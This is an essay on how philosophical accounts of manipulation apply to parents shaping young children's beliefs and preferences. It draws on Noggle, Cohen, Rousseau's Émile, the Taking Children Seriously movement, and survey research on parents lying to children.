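# Manipulation in how parents shape children's beliefs and preferences

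## What is manipulation, and what is different about children?

Manipulation is influence that works by trickery, by improper pressure or by bypassing a person's reason. Philosophers usually distinguish it from rational persuasion, which gives people reasons and leaves the decision to them, and from coercion, which makes the consequences of refusing too bad to accept. Both are better understood than manipulation. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, dates the first philosophical papers on the meaning of the word only to the 1970s. Most of the work since then concerns adults, such as patients, voters, shoppers and lovers. This work is hard to apply to parents and small children, because parents know far more than their children, control nearly everything the children need, and form much of what the children come to believe and want. People call some of this influence manipulation and some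 of it good upbringing, but they often cannot say what the difference is.

Suppose a parent wants a four-year-old to leave a playground, but the child wants to stay. The parent could explain that supper is in half an hour and it is getting cold. They could offer a biscuit at the gate. They could say "I'm going now, with or without you" and start walking. Or they could say that the playground is about to close, when it stays open until eight.

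*Manipulation and Influence* (Dunstan, 2023) gives a similar example. A father wants his son to go to bed. He first argues that the boy will be tired at school, then promises ice cream for breakfast that he does not intend to serve, and finally threatens a week without television. Dunstan calls these persuasion, manipulation and coercion. The labels seem about right, but explaining why is surprisingly hard.

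### Three accounts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which the philosopher Robert Noggle wrote and last revised in March 2026, sorts most theories into three rough families. (Noggle is also a leading defender of one of them.)

On the first view, manipulation bypasses the target's reason. The biscuit is a fair test case, because the child who goes to the gate for it has not thought about supper or the cold. Moti Gorin holds that manipulation deliberately fails to track reasons. One of the ways he lists closely fits the parent. The influencer acts because the target has a good reason to do something, but gets the target to do it for a different reason. For Cass Sunstein, an influence is manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage the target's capacity to reflect. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden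 influence, which a person is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The biscuit is not hidden, so theories in the same family disagree about whether it is manipulation.

The job interview is the standard counterexample to the view that influence is manipulative if it bypasses reasoning. A smart suit worn on one morning is very weak evidence of how someone will work, but it impresses the interviewers anyway, without engaging their reasoning. Hardly anyone calls that manipulation; Cohen remarks that we would call it dressing appropriately. A friendly pat on a discouraged colleague's shoulder raises the same problem. The account can be narrowed to hidden influence, but then it no longer covers nagging and guilt trips, which the target can hardly fail to notice. The problem gets worse with small children, because so much of looking after them (singing, tone of voice, a hug at the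 right moment) influences them without any argument.

The second family treats manipulation as trickery, and the lie about closing time is the obvious case. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) holds that beliefs, desires and emotions each have standards. A belief should be true, and people should attend to it when it is relevant. A desire should fit what the person thinks there is most reason to do. An emotion should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. On his account, manipulating someone means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of these standards. Lying is one way to do this, but a parent who thinks the neighbourhood dogs are harmless also manipulates a child by talking about them until the child is frightened enough to leave.

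For Noggle, the relevant standards are the influencer's own. This keeps manipulation parallel to lying, since a liar asserts what he believes is false, whether or not it turns out to be true. It also means that at least the influencer is in a position to know whether manipulation is going on. On this view, a parent who misreads the sign and sincerely announces that the playground is closing is not manipulating anyone.

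The trickery account also does not count much non-rational influence as manipulation. Someone who describes starving children vividly, so that a listener will give their suffering what the speaker considers its proper weight, is engaged in moral persuasion. Noggle accepts the uncomfortable consequence that a sincere racist who stirs up fear is not manipulating, though he may be doing something worse. It follows that parents never manipulate their children, however hard they push, if they pass on only what they believe and stir only the feelings they think fitting. That is a lot to concede, and a reason to doubt that all manipulation is trickery.

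The usual counterexamples are cases of open pressure, and Cohen discusses one from family life. Your partner wants to go camping and you don't, and while you're discussing it, your partner calls out to ask the children who wants to go. They cheer. You judge, correctly, that going is now better than disappointing them. Your partner has pressured you, but you believe nothing false and you see exactly what has happened. Noggle's more recent work tries to fit pressure into the same account by arguing that it succeeds when the target gives in against their own better judgement, which is also a mistake. The camping case is still a counterexample, because giving in was the sensible thing to do.

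"I'm going now" belongs with the third family, which starts from pressure short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a physician who lets a patient see that refusing a drug will cause displeasure. The patient remains unconvinced but takes the drug to stay on good terms. Joel Feinberg likewise places manipulation below coercion on a spectrum of force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that most writers in this group claim only that pressure is one way of manipulating. The fact that a lie can manipulate without pressure is therefore no objection to their view.

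Accounts that explain manipulation as pressure face the problem that the amount of pressure is a poor guide to which kind of influence is being used. Cohen compares a gang member who will beat you up unless you hand over your shoes with a bored rich man who offers a million dollars for them. The offer may well be harder to resist, yet only the threat is coercion. Similarly, "If you don't accept that job offer, I will leave you" can be an honest reminder of the consequences of a choice, manipulative pressure, or intimidation, depending on the couple, even though the words and the penalty are the same each time.

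Whether the playground threat is coercive may depend on who hears it. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver count an incentive as coercive when it is so strong that one could not reasonably expect any rational person to resist it. An adult who hears "I'm going, with or without you" at a party can find another way home, but a four-year-old can't, so what would be mild pressure on a friend may be coercion here. The parent is also bluffing, since they don't intend to leave the child behind, and that makes the threat manipulation on the trickery account as well.

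Even explaining one's reasons to a child can be manipulative. Dunstan imagines Bill, who gives his colleague Ben only good reasons to quit but never mentions that they are both candidates for the same promotion. A parent who tells a child they need to get home for supper, without mentioning that the parent is hurrying back for a football match, is doing something at least close to this.

Some philosophers respond by joining the accounts with an "or". Joel Rudinow, in 1978, defined manipulation as either deceiving someone or playing on their supposed weakness. Cohen doubts that any definition will work and treats manipulation as a cluster concept, with clear cases but no sharp boundary. Anne Barnhill's advice is probably the most useful for judging parents. She suggests identifying the feature of the influence that prompts the charge of manipulation, then asking whether influence of that sort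 is a problem.

### Manipulative and wrong are different questions

Whether an act is manipulative is a separate question from whether it is wrong. Allen Wood argues that the definition of manipulation should not include a moral verdict, so that calling an act manipulative states a fact that can then be a reason to condemn it. Few philosophers think that manipulation is always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and whose friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. The friend plausibly does the right thing, though it would still have been better to find another way.

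On one view, manipulation always counts against an act to some degree, even when something else outweighs it. The parent at the playground who lied about closing time would then have had a reason to prefer a ten-minute warning, if a warning would have worked. On another view, there is only a presumption against manipulation, and some settings cancel it, as a card game does for bluffing. If looking after small children is such a setting, the fact that the lie was manipulative gave the parent no reason to prefer the warning.

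People who write about children are often relaxed about manipulation. Cohen's examples of manipulation on an ordinary morning include a parent who gets a daughter out of her pyjamas by telling her that she is truly a grown-up if she can dress faster than the parent. *Is It Morally Permissible for Parents to Attempt to Convince Their Children* (Hohl, 2025) gives as an example of acceptable manipulation a parent who prevents a tantrum by holding up two outfits to give a toddler the illusion of choice. *Benign Manipulation in Education* (Inon, 2022) calls benign manipulation, meaning manipulation for the good of the person being manipulated, an integral part of educational relationships.

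This tolerance does not extend to adults. If a husband got his wife dressed with the same two-outfit trick, most people would find it insulting. The usual accounts of why manipulation is wrong suggest an explanation for the difference. Noggle says that manipulation is an affront to a person as a rational and moral agent. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) adds an argument from welfare, that manipulators replace the choices of people who probably know more about their own lives. A four-year-old is only partly a rational agent, and the parent usually does know more about supper and bedtime. Both arguments are therefore weaker for young children, but they still have some force. A child often knows better than her parent whether she is tired or frightened of the slide.

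### What is different about children

Children's limited capacity to reason is the most visible difference, but it is easy to overstate. Hohl points out that children typically start asking "why" around two or three, and may already be asking about the nature of God at four or five. A four-year-old at the playground can follow the reason "supper is soon", but she mostly can't weigh it fairly against ten more minutes on the swings or check whether it is true.

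A child also depends on the person influencing her for food, for the way home, and for affection, so the same tactic affects her differently than it would an adult. If a friend sulks, an adult risks one friendship among several. A parent is the person the child needs most, so the parent's displeasure can work as a threat even when the parent doesn't intend one.

A child also cannot leave her parents, while an adult can see less of a manipulative friend. Hohl describes the parent-child relationship as coercive and nonvoluntary, with a massive effect on the child's life, drawing on the political philosopher Matthew Clayton's comparison between parents and the state. The child has few other people to ask, and she may not be able to check a claim herself, whereas an adult who doubts that the playground is closing can read the sign.

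The fourth difference, less obvious but probably the most fundamental, is that parents form a child's preferences as well as using them. The standard examples of manipulation start with a target who already has plans and values. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya intends to do one thing, Irving wants her to do another, and he works on the fears, loyalties and doubts she already has. A parent can use a child's existing preferences in the same way, as the biscuit shows. But the way a parent handles a few hundred departures from the playground also helps to settle whether the child expects reasons or rewards, and whether the child takes adults at their word. Hohl stresses that children form their values in the same years when they are not yet capable of full autonomy.

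In debates about free will, "manipulation" usually means programming all or most of a person's mental states, typically by brain surgery, brainwashing or a supernatural being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this global manipulation, distinguishes it from ordinary manipulation, and notes that few people have explored how the two connect. Upbringing falls between them. Parents use methods as ordinary as Irving's, but over fifteen years the extent of their influence comes closer to that of global manipulation.

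### Two gaps and a claim

Two kinds of inequality recur in this discussion. The *capacity gap* is the difference between two people in their ability to understand and weigh reasons. The *prediction gap* is the difference between two parties in their ability to foresee and steer what the other will think and want. They often occur together, but one can exist without the other. A confidence trickster may reason no better than the professor he is deceiving, yet know exactly which compliment will get the professor to hand over money. A parent reasons far better than a toddler, but may have no idea what will set off the next tantrum.

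The gaps suggest that the concept of manipulation might apply only between rough equals. If so, most worries about parental manipulation would be unfounded. One argument for this rests on the capacity gap. Manipulation bypasses or misleads a person's ability to reason, and a baby hardly has that ability. The other argument rests on the prediction gap. If a parent could foresee exactly what each of the four tactics would do to the child, then choosing to explain would be choosing an outcome just as much as choosing to lie, and guiding would start to look the same as manipulating. The two are already hard to tell apart among adults. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, an essay about building AI systems that help people without manipulating them, treats the difference between giving counsel and manipulating as an unsolved problem, because human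 goals are unsettled and open to influence.

Ordinary usage is against the claim. People say that swindlers manipulate the confused and the very old, and they think the inequality makes it worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise observes that, if manipulation is trickery, less sophisticated people should be especially vulnerable to it. Manipulation also seems to run uphill. Children work on their parents, often because they have no other way of getting what they want, and a theory on which a child could never act manipulatively would be hard to believe. (Noggle does excuse much childish sulking, on the ground that the child sincerely thinks her wishes matter most.)

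None of this refutes the claim outright, partly because the claim can mean two things. It may mean that the word "manipulation" does not apply when the gap between two people is wide enough, so that lying to a child about closing time is no more manipulation than rocking a baby to sleep. Or it may mean that the lie is manipulation but isn't wrong, because what makes manipulation wrong is that it slights an equal. A swindler who preys on the very old is a difficult case for both readings. But his victims were once his equals, and they had settled values for him to betray. A four-year-old is still acquiring her values, partly from the parent who lies to her about the playground being closed.

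## Can a child be manipulated before it can reason for itself?

Inon quotes a parent who used to drive a baby home from his grandparents' house, a mile away, by a route long enough to put him to sleep, which sometimes took more than half an hour. At two and a half, the boy asked why it was so quick to get to Nana and Gramp's house and took so long to get home. The parent called the detours manipulation. Inon agrees but sees nothing objectionable in them.

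The boy in this story had no opinion about routes as a baby, so there was none for anyone to bypass. By two and a half, he had noticed something odd and wanted to know why.

### The accounts at two, seven and thirteen

If manipulation is influence that bypasses reason, it is unclear what counts as manipulating someone who has hardly any reason to bypass. There are two versions of this account, and neither distinguishes singing a toddler a lullaby from frightening the child with a lie. If manipulation includes every influence that doesn't work through the child's own reasoning, then the detour is manipulation, but so are lullabies, cuddles and almost everything else that anyone does for a child under two. If a person's reason can be bypassed only when that person could have reasoned about the matter, then the detour isn't manipulation, but neither is telling a toddler that a monster in the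 cellar eats children who get out of bed.

A defender could say that the account should consider whatever reasoning the child is capable of. This works well enough for a seven-year-old, who can follow the case for an early night and will argue for exceptions. The account applies to a thirteen-year-old almost as it does to an adult. (Hohl doesn't count teenagers as children, because she reserves the word for people who can't yet make their own judgements about how to live.) It also seems right that a trick that was harmless at two can become manipulative as the child grows. But a toddler can't assess the evidence about monsters at all, so the account still doesn't count the story about the monster in the cellar as manipulative.

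Another repair would take into account the reasoning the child will be capable of later. Hugh LaFollette argues in *Circumscribed Autonomy* that treating young children as if they had no autonomy makes it harder for them to become autonomous adults. This is a good objection to a whole style of upbringing, but it doesn't explain why telling a child about a monster on one night seems shabby, since that probably does no lasting damage to the child's reasoning.

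Noggle's trickery account does better, because it requires very little of the child. On this account, a parent manipulates a child by trying to give the child a belief, desire or emotion that is faulty by the parent's own standards. Even a two-year-old has some beliefs and a great many emotions. The parent who invents the monster thinks there is nothing in the cellar to fear, so the story is manipulation at two, at seven and, if it still worked, at thirteen. The gap in capacity between parent and child makes the trick easier to play, but doesn't change why it is manipulation. The lullaby isn't manipulation, since a tired baby ought to feel calm. The detour isn't either, because the boy's parents weren't trying to give him the odd idea of the way home that he ended up with. If they had answered his question by inventing a traffic jam, they would have been trying to give him a false belief,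 and that would have been manipulation.

The account has a lower limit. A newborn probably has no beliefs, so nobody can deceive one, though people can certainly frighten one. A harder problem is that parents hold small children to different standards from their own. A mother who walks calmly past moving traffic may think that a two-year-old, who can't judge speed, ought to be scared of anything with wheels. If she stirs up that fear, she produces an emotion she thinks is right for a two-year-old but excessive in an adult. It would be odd to call this manipulation. But a father might likewise say that small children ought to believe in the monster, because the belief keeps them in bed. The best answer is that Noggle's standards concern truth and fit, not usefulness. The mother thinks the fear fits because cars really are dangerous to her daughter, whereas the father defends belief in the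 monster only because it is useful.

On the pressure account, the pattern across ages is less regular. Pressure requires a target who can foresee the penalty. A father who lifts a screaming two-year-old into the bath is using force, not pressing her to decide anything. "No story unless you get in" works on a seven-year-old, who can picture the evening without the story. A thirteen-year-old can put up with more and has other people to turn to, but also has more to lose, such as a phone or a weekend with friends. So a child's exposure to this kind of manipulation need not fall steadily with age and may well rise for a while.

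### Two outfits

Hohl's example of offering a toddler two outfits is a good test because the trick is so mild. It is also hard to find the illusion of choice in it. If the parent will honour either answer, the toddler really does choose between red and blue, and nobody has told her that she can also choose whether to get dressed.

On the trickery account, whether a parent is manipulating a child depends on the details. A parent who hides the dinosaur jumper and says "these are the only clean ones" is manipulating. So is a parent who hopes the girl will think that getting dressed was her own idea. A parent who only offers red or blue is drawing her attention away from whether to dress. Noggle counts failing to attend to something relevant as a fault, but the parent may sincerely think that this question is settled and needs no attention from her. On Gorin's view, that manipulation deliberately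 fails to track reasons, the offer is manipulative even if it is honest, because the parent wants her dressed for the cold and she gets dressed because she likes red.

A seven-year-old offered a choice of two outfits is likely to say "neither", and the parent's reply shows what kind of offer it was. Replying "you do have to get dressed, but pick something else if you like" removes the illusion but keeps most of the offer's usefulness. A thirteen-year-old would probably be insulted by the original offer.

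In *Taking Children Seriously*, a talk arguing that children should have the same freedom as adults, Fitz-Claridge (2021) rejects limited choices even when parents offer them honestly. She asks whether being allowed to "choose" from a prescribed range of options would give you power or reduce it. A toddler choosing clothes does have less freedom than a diner choosing from a menu, because the diner can leave and the toddler has to get dressed. Still, a parent who says "We're getting dressed now. Red or blue?" hides nothing. The remaining objection is to control, not manipulation, and it would apply equally to a parent who offered no choice.

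### Benign manipulation and what children can claim

Inon started thinking about manipulation when he became a teacher. After one of his first days on the job, he thought he had never lied so much in one day. He had told students he was sure they could do things when he wasn't sure, and he had acted as if exams mattered more than he thought they did.

Inon's definition of benign manipulation has three conditions. One person intentionally influences another's beliefs, desires, emotions or behaviour. The influence is neither coercion nor "ideal reasoning", which means offering good reasons that the influencer did not create (a threat, for example, creates a reason to obey). And the influencer has good reasons to believe, and does not just sincerely believe, that the influence will benefit the other person. Inon imagines Jehovah's Witness parents who tell their child a false story about blood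 transfusions so that he won't have one. They believe they are helping him, but Inon thinks they are mistaken.

This very broad category includes the long drive home. It would also include Plato's plan to tell the citizens of his ideal state that they were all born from the earth, if there were good reason to think the myth would benefit them. Inon can accept such a broad category because he agrees with the philosopher Marcia Baron that some manipulation isn't even regrettable. He judges each case by its consequences, its effect on both parties' understanding of the situation, and whether it breaches the trust between them.

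People rarely ask about the manipulator's understanding as well as the child's, though for parents this may be the most useful question. A parent who gets through every morning by offering a choice of two outfits may never find out that the child hates getting dressed because of a scratchy collar. The test of trust applies even to the youngest children, because children trust before they can reason. A baby can't follow an argument about bedtime, but it already relies on particular people, who can let it down.

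Inon also has a reason for treating children differently that does not depend on denying them autonomy. Adults usually have a better grasp of reality than children, so it makes sense for them to try to influence children more often. But adults don't always know better, so he would still apply the criteria case by case. One of his cases is a teacher who pretends to expect a lot from a weak student, hoping the expectation will fulfil itself. He concludes that this is sometimes wise but should not be a teacher's default.

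The problem with any such test is that the person influencing the child also judges whether the influence passes, and a toddler cannot challenge that judgment. John Tillson, a philosopher of education, holds instead that an influence wrongs a child when it violates one of the child's valid claims. He bases those claims on the child's interests in wellbeing, future autonomy, and receiving equal concern and respect.

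Shaping a child can't by itself violate a claim. Tillson (2018), in *Is All Formative Influence Immoral?*, distinguishes influence on what children do from influence on the kind of people they become, and he doubts that anyone could avoid the second kind. He can be fairly confident that he had no such influence on Alexander the Great, but only because they could never have met. Children without adults to raise them would be feral at best. Tillson also rejects the idea that a child contains one perfect adult, like a statue in a block of marble, which parents could spoil by interfering. Quite different upbringings can be equally good, and some natural talents, such as a talent for picking pockets, are not worth encouraging.

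Tillson's view covers children who can't yet reason because it appeals to their interest in future autonomy. A two-year-old has little autonomy to violate now, but has a strong interest in becoming a person who can weigh evidence. Tillson thinks children have a claim against indoctrination, meaning teaching that leaves their beliefs resistant to evidence and argument, because it threatens to damage their ability to reason and denies them the chance to judge for themselves.

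The view is less helpful in explaining what is wrong with a single small trick. Telling a two-year-old that there is a monster in the cellar won't stop her from learning to reason. Perhaps it shows a lack of respect, but it isn't obvious what it means to respect a two-year-old's judgement. It may be simplest to appeal to her wellbeing, and say that she has a claim not to lie awake terrified for her parents' convenience.

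### Rousseau's tutor

In the monster case, the child is frightened and believes something false. Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Émile* (1762), a treatise on education that follows a boy and his tutor, describes a case in which the boy is taught something true and is delighted with the lesson.

Émile wants to know what use astronomy is. The next day the tutor takes him for a walk before lunch in the woods near the town of Montmorency, and Émile thinks they are lost. He is hot, hungry and in tears. The tutor knows the town is just behind the bushes, but he pretends to be lost too and asks what time it is. It is noon, when shadows point north. They had observed the day before that the forest lies north of the town, so the town must be in the opposite direction from the shadows. With some prompting, Émile works this out, catches sight of Montmorency, and announces that astronomy is good for something.

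It is hard to fault the tutor on the bypassing account, because Émile reasoned more than he would have in a lecture. On the trickery account, the tutor could be faulted for giving Émile two false beliefs, that they were lost and that the tutor was as helpless as the boy. These don't seem very serious, since a surprise party involves about as much deception. But the hosts of a surprise party admit the deception afterward, and Rousseau's tutor doesn't intend to.

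This kind of staging is the tutor's general method. Rousseau advises him to let the pupil always think he is master while the tutor really is. The pupil should do only what he wants, but want only what the tutor wants him to do, and he should never take a step the tutor has not foreseen. Rousseau openly calls this subjection, and writes that no subjection is so perfect as the kind that "keeps the appearance of liberty".

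Even if every lesson were as sound as the one about the shadows, Émile would still have a false belief about where his lessons come from. He thinks he has found out how the world works through his own experience, but an adult chose what he would experience. This matters because people discount what they hear when they know someone wants them to believe it. A boy whose tutor lectures him on astronomy can wonder whether the tutor just happens to like astronomy. Émile doesn't know there is anything to discount, so if the tutor is wrong about something, he will think he learned it from his own experience.

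Another story in the book shows how this can go wrong. Rousseau describes looking after a boy who threatened to go out alone. Rousseau let him go, but first arranged a public scene and asked a friend to follow the boy unseen. Neighbours remarked that he must be a naughty child whose family had turned him out. The boy came home ashamed and never made the threat again. But much of what humbled him was staged, so what he learned about the streets was partly false. Rousseau adds, with apparent satisfaction, that the boy became frightened whenever his tutor was silent.

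A tutor could avoid lying by choosing walks on which instructive things were likely to happen, which is roughly what parents do when they leave an atlas lying about. That seems fine as long as it isn't the whole of the child's life. Such a child usually also has cousins, neighbours and a school that the parents did not arrange, and can learn from them what the parents got wrong. Hohl holds that parents may shape a child's values only if the child has outside influences like these. Rousseau's ideal pupil has none, because his tutor arranges everything around him.

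### Does knowing more give a right to control?

Taking Children Seriously, a movement that took shape in the 1990s, also starts from the possibility that the adult is mistaken. Its main writers include Fitz-Claridge and the physicist David Deutsch. It holds that parents should share their best theories with their children and argue for them, but never coerce, manipulate or pressure children into acting on them.

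The argument starts from how adults treat each other. A nutritionist knows more about food than most people but has no right to control what they eat, and hardly anyone thinks the best-informed people may coerce the rest. So superior knowledge does not give anyone a right to control an adult, and anyone who thinks it gives a right to control children has to explain what else is different. The usual explanation is that children are irrational. Fitz-Claridge replies that people mistake a baby's lack of knowledge for irrationality, and points out that young children can learn as many as twenty words a day whether or not anyone teaches them.

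The argument about error is probably the strongest part of the case. In *Taking Children Seriously and fallibilism*, Deutsch (1997) argues that being convinced of a theory does not show that it is true, so people need ways of handling disagreement that do not assume that they themselves are right. A parent who overrules a child, or steers her without her knowledge, loses a critic who might have been right. Taking Children Seriously's *What do you have against coercion?* gives an older version of the argument from the philosopher William Godwin, who says that if a parent's right over a child rests on superior reason, "in that reason let him confide", meaning that the parent should be willing to rely on giving the child his reasons.

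On this view, children still need guidance. Fitz-Claridge compares a child to a novice climber, who needs an expert guide but remains in charge of her own life. But the view rules out much of ordinary parenting. Fitz-Claridge (1994) objects to a popular advice book in which a parent praises a child for putting away the laundry by saying that "now we have time for an extra story". She calls this a lie, since no family schedules its day that tightly, and compares the book to Rousseau's supposedly natural consequences.

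She has a point about inconsistency. Francis Schrag observes in *Child in the Moral Order* that even fierce opponents of paternalism, such as John Stuart Mill and Robert Nozick, readily accept it for children.

Fitz-Claridge answers the obvious objection, that children run into roads, by saying she would pull a child out of the path of a lorry just as she would pull a friend, because anyone would want that. A stranger once did it for her. This justifies the rescue, but it is hard to see where the reasoning stops. Utne Reader's *Taking Children Seriously* describes Jane, a four-year-old who won't brush her teeth because it hurts. Her mother explains cavities, but Jane doesn't yet have the knowledge or experience to understand. If she did, she would probably want clean teeth, so the same argument would justify making her brush, and then enforcing bedtime and vegetables. That would leave little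 disagreement with ordinary parents. But if Jane's refusal settles the matter, she may lose teeth because of something she couldn't have understood at four.

Fitz-Claridge would say that the rescuer acts on what the child would want, whereas ordinary parents act on what they think is good for her. That difference is real for a thirteen-year-old, who has settled wants and can state them, but the two are very hard to tell apart when a four-year-old faces a question she can't yet understand.

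Evidence from child development also counts against part of the position. In *Running into the street*, Fitz-Claridge (1994) wrote that she would rather a child understood why traffic is dangerous than was safe only while a parent held on. Critics replied that young children struggle to connect cause and effect when the effect is irregular, as it is on roads, where most of the time no car comes. She dismissed the appeal to brain development as pseudoscience. But *Taking the child's perspective seriously*, by Thornton, Pearson and colleagues, reports that children have disproportionately many pedestrian accidents and often fail to apply the road skills they have. The same research found that children from five to fifteen use systematic criteria to judge who has behaved properly on the road. So children do reason about roads, as Fitz-Claridge would expect, but their understanding does not reliably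 keep them safe. In a later note, she grants that it isn't always obvious how to handle such dangers and suggests that earlier coercion may have stopped some children from learning about them.

Deutsch says that argument might refute the theory, but experiment could not. That is fair for a claim about what rights children have, but much less convincing for Fitz-Claridge's claim that children are as rational as adults, which is at least partly about what children can do.

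Parents can also do something other than obey Jane or ignore her. *How Should Children Be Heard?* (2003) describes treating a person's view as consultative, meaning she has a right to express it, but it isn't enough to settle what happens. Jane's mother can take the pain seriously, buy a softer brush, and still insist. As Jane gets older, more of her views should settle things, and by the time she is thirteen, Taking Children Seriously is right about a lot.

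Even where the reply from safety succeeds, it supports open control far better than it supports manipulation. It gives a mother good reason to grip a two-year-old's hand beside a road, or to brush Jane's teeth over her protests, but very little reason to invent a monster that lives in the drains. A child whose mother openly overrules her at least knows who made the decision, and can raise it again when she is seven.

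## When is lying to a child manipulation?

The story about the monster in the drains is plainly a lie, but much of what parents tell small children is untrue in ways that are harder to classify. Parents say that a baby grows in its mother's tummy, that a dead dog has gone to live on a farm, that the playground is about to close, or that Santa is coming tonight.

Saying that a baby grows in its mother's tummy is a simplification, which later learning will refine. Saying that a dead pet went to live on a farm is a comforting falsehood, a made-up closing time is a lie told to get compliance, and Santa is a fiction that a whole family keeps up together. On Noggle's trickery account, whether a lie is manipulative depends on the parent's own standards for what the child should believe and feel. One way to apply the account is to ask how the parent would feel if the child worked out the truth that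 evening.

### Four kinds of untruth

A mother who tells her three-year-old that a baby is growing in her tummy is saying something strictly false, but she isn't manipulating her daughter. She is trying to convey as much of the truth as a child that age can understand. If her daughter asked whether the baby gets wet when Mummy drinks, she would probably be delighted, and would explain that the baby has a separate place of its own. Other answers only look like simplifications. *Parenting by Lying* (Setoh, Low and colleagues, 2023), a review of the research, gives the example of a parent who says the sky is blue because that is the birds' favourite colour. The parent may be joking, or may be hiding that they don't know. Either way, when the child learns about light, she will have to drop this answer rather than refine it.

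When a parent tells a child that her dead dog has gone to live on a farm, the plan fails if she soon finds out the truth. The parent wants her to believe something the parent thinks is false, and to be less sad than the parent thinks a dog's death warrants. The trickery account therefore counts the lie as manipulation on two grounds, the belief and the emotion. It also counts "That was beautiful piano playing" after a terrible performance. The account uses the same word for these lies as for a swindle, which may seem harsh, because it concerns what the influencer is trying to do to someone's mind, not whom the influence is supposed to help.

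The lie about closing time fails the same test. Lies of this sort often come with a threat, such as "I'll call the police if you hit your sister again" from a parent who doesn't intend to call anyone. Like the bluff about leaving the playground, this threat pressures the child as well as deceiving them.

Santa is the hardest case to classify because the child's part in the fiction changes as she grows. When a father growls and says he is a bear, his daughter knows he isn't, so he doesn't deceive her. A four-year-old who believes in Santa isn't pretending along with the adults, so on the trickery account they are manipulating her, even if they do it affectionately. By nine she may have worked out the truth and be keeping quiet for her little brother's sake, in which case she now shares the fiction with the adults. Her parents would be sorry if she found out at four, but a bit worried if she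 still believed at fourteen. However, a parent who says that Santa brings nothing to children who won't go to bed is telling a compliance lie, like a parent who threatens to call the police.

Parents usually mean well when they lie to their children. Their intentions affect how bad a lie is, but they don't settle whether it is manipulation, because manipulation can be well meant. Parents' intentions are also more mixed than they may realise. *The honest truth about lying parents* (2025), based on interviews with forty Dutch caregivers, sorts their lies into eleven kinds, including lies to protect the parent's privacy and lies to look better as a parent. Some lies came from a conviction, such as "I must protect my child", and others from feeling overwhelmed. A parent who says the shop has run out of sweets may want to protect the child's teeth, save money and avoid a tantrum at the till.

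In *Children's perspectives on parental lying and its effect on trust*, a pilot study of 62 Dutch children aged eight to twelve, the children judged lies that benefit the child more kindly than lies that benefit the parent, and expected the selfish lies to damage trust in the parent more. That is a good reason for parents to be honest with themselves about why they are lying, although lies that benefit the child are no less deceptive.

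### How common is it?

Psychologists call lying to influence a child's behaviour or feelings "parenting by lying", a name Heyman, Luu and Lee introduced in 2009. They showed American parents nine examples, and 78 percent had said something similar to at least one. Parents strongly committed to teaching that lying is always wrong were no less likely to have done it.

Heyman, Hsu and colleagues (2013), in *Instrumental lying by parents in the US and China*, asked 114 American and 85 Chinese parents about sixteen lies meant to change a child's behaviour, four each about eating, leaving or staying, misbehaviour and spending money. In the American group, 84 percent had told at least one, compared with 98 percent in the Chinese group. The most common lie in both countries was a false threat to leave the child behind, which at least two-thirds of parents in each group had made. Nearly half of the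 American parents and more than two-thirds of the Chinese parents had falsely promised to buy a toy another day. Only one of the sixteen lies, that there was no more candy in the house, was more common among the Americans.

The two groups differed in more than nationality. For example, 77 percent of the American parents had a college degree, compared with 29 percent of the Chinese parents. But education probably doesn't explain the gap, because Chinese parents with degrees reported more categories of lie than those without.

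The headline figures don't show how often parents lie, because the survey asked only whether a parent had ever said such a thing. A parent who once claimed in a toy shop to have no money counts the same as one who threatens to call the police every week. A review by Setoh and colleagues cites a survey in which 90 percent of young American adults said their parents had lied to them, but only 5 percent said their parents had done so often.

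Parents don't much approve of these lies, either. On a scale from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good), the American parents rated them 2.0 on average and the Chinese parents 2.3. The Chinese parents were more tolerant than the Americans of lies by parents but less tolerant of lies by children. Children seem to notice double standards like this. McGill University's *Experts* (2026) describes a study in which 127 children aged five to twelve heard stories about parents whose words and actions on honesty either matched or clashed. When they clashed, the children relied more on what the parent did to predict how another child would act, and thought worse of the parent.

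### Do these lies harm children?

The best-known evidence of harm is a survey of 379 young adults in Singapore, reported by Setoh, Zhao and colleagues (2019) in *Parenting by lying in childhood is associated with negative developmental outcomes*. The participants' average age was about 22, and most came from a developmental psychology class. They answered "yes", "no" or "don't remember" when asked whether their parents had told them each of the same sixteen lies. On average they recalled about six. They also reported how often they now lied to their parents and filled in standard questionnaires about their psychological problems.

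People who recalled more lies reported more lying to their parents (a correlation of 0.18) and more aggression and rule-breaking (0.19). The correlation with psychopathic traits, such as selfishness and impulsiveness, was 0.12. For anxiety, depression and withdrawal it was 0.09, too small to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. These relationships are weak. Even at 0.19, the number of recalled lies accounts for less than 4 percent of the variation in aggression and rule-breaking.

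These weak correlations could arise even if the lies did no harm. Suppose a student who has fallen out with her father is unhappy and lies to him about where she spends her weekends. When the questionnaire asks whether her parents ever threatened to call the police, she says yes. A friend who gets on well with his parents heard the same threat at the same age but has forgotten it, so he ticks "don't remember", which doesn't count towards the score. Enough pairs like this would produce a correlation between reported parental lies and students' problems even if every parent had told the same lies.

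The child's temperament could also explain both the parents' lying and the child's later trouble. An impulsive boy who fights leaving the playground every time gives his parents more occasions to lie than his calm sister does, and he may well have more trouble at 22 whatever they tell him. McGill University reports that children who lied frequently were also more likely to show early aggression and impulsivity in a long-running Quebec study.

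Parents' lies may also correlate with children's problems because harsh parents lie more and their harshness causes the problems. *Authoritarian parenting at 4.5 years predicts children's cheating at 6 years* (2026), as summarised by the National University of Singapore, followed 479 families and found that children with stricter, more controlling fathers were more likely to cheat at a dart game about a year and a half later. *From vulnerability to duplicity* links maltreatment in childhood to more frequent lying. The Singapore analysis adjusted for income, age and gender, but not for how harsh the parents were.

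Setoh and colleagues concede most of this, including that people who lie to their parents may be biased towards recalling their parents' lies. In their statistical model, parents' lies lead to the grown child's lies, which lead to psychological problems. But they measured everything at about the same time, so they assumed this order rather than observing it.

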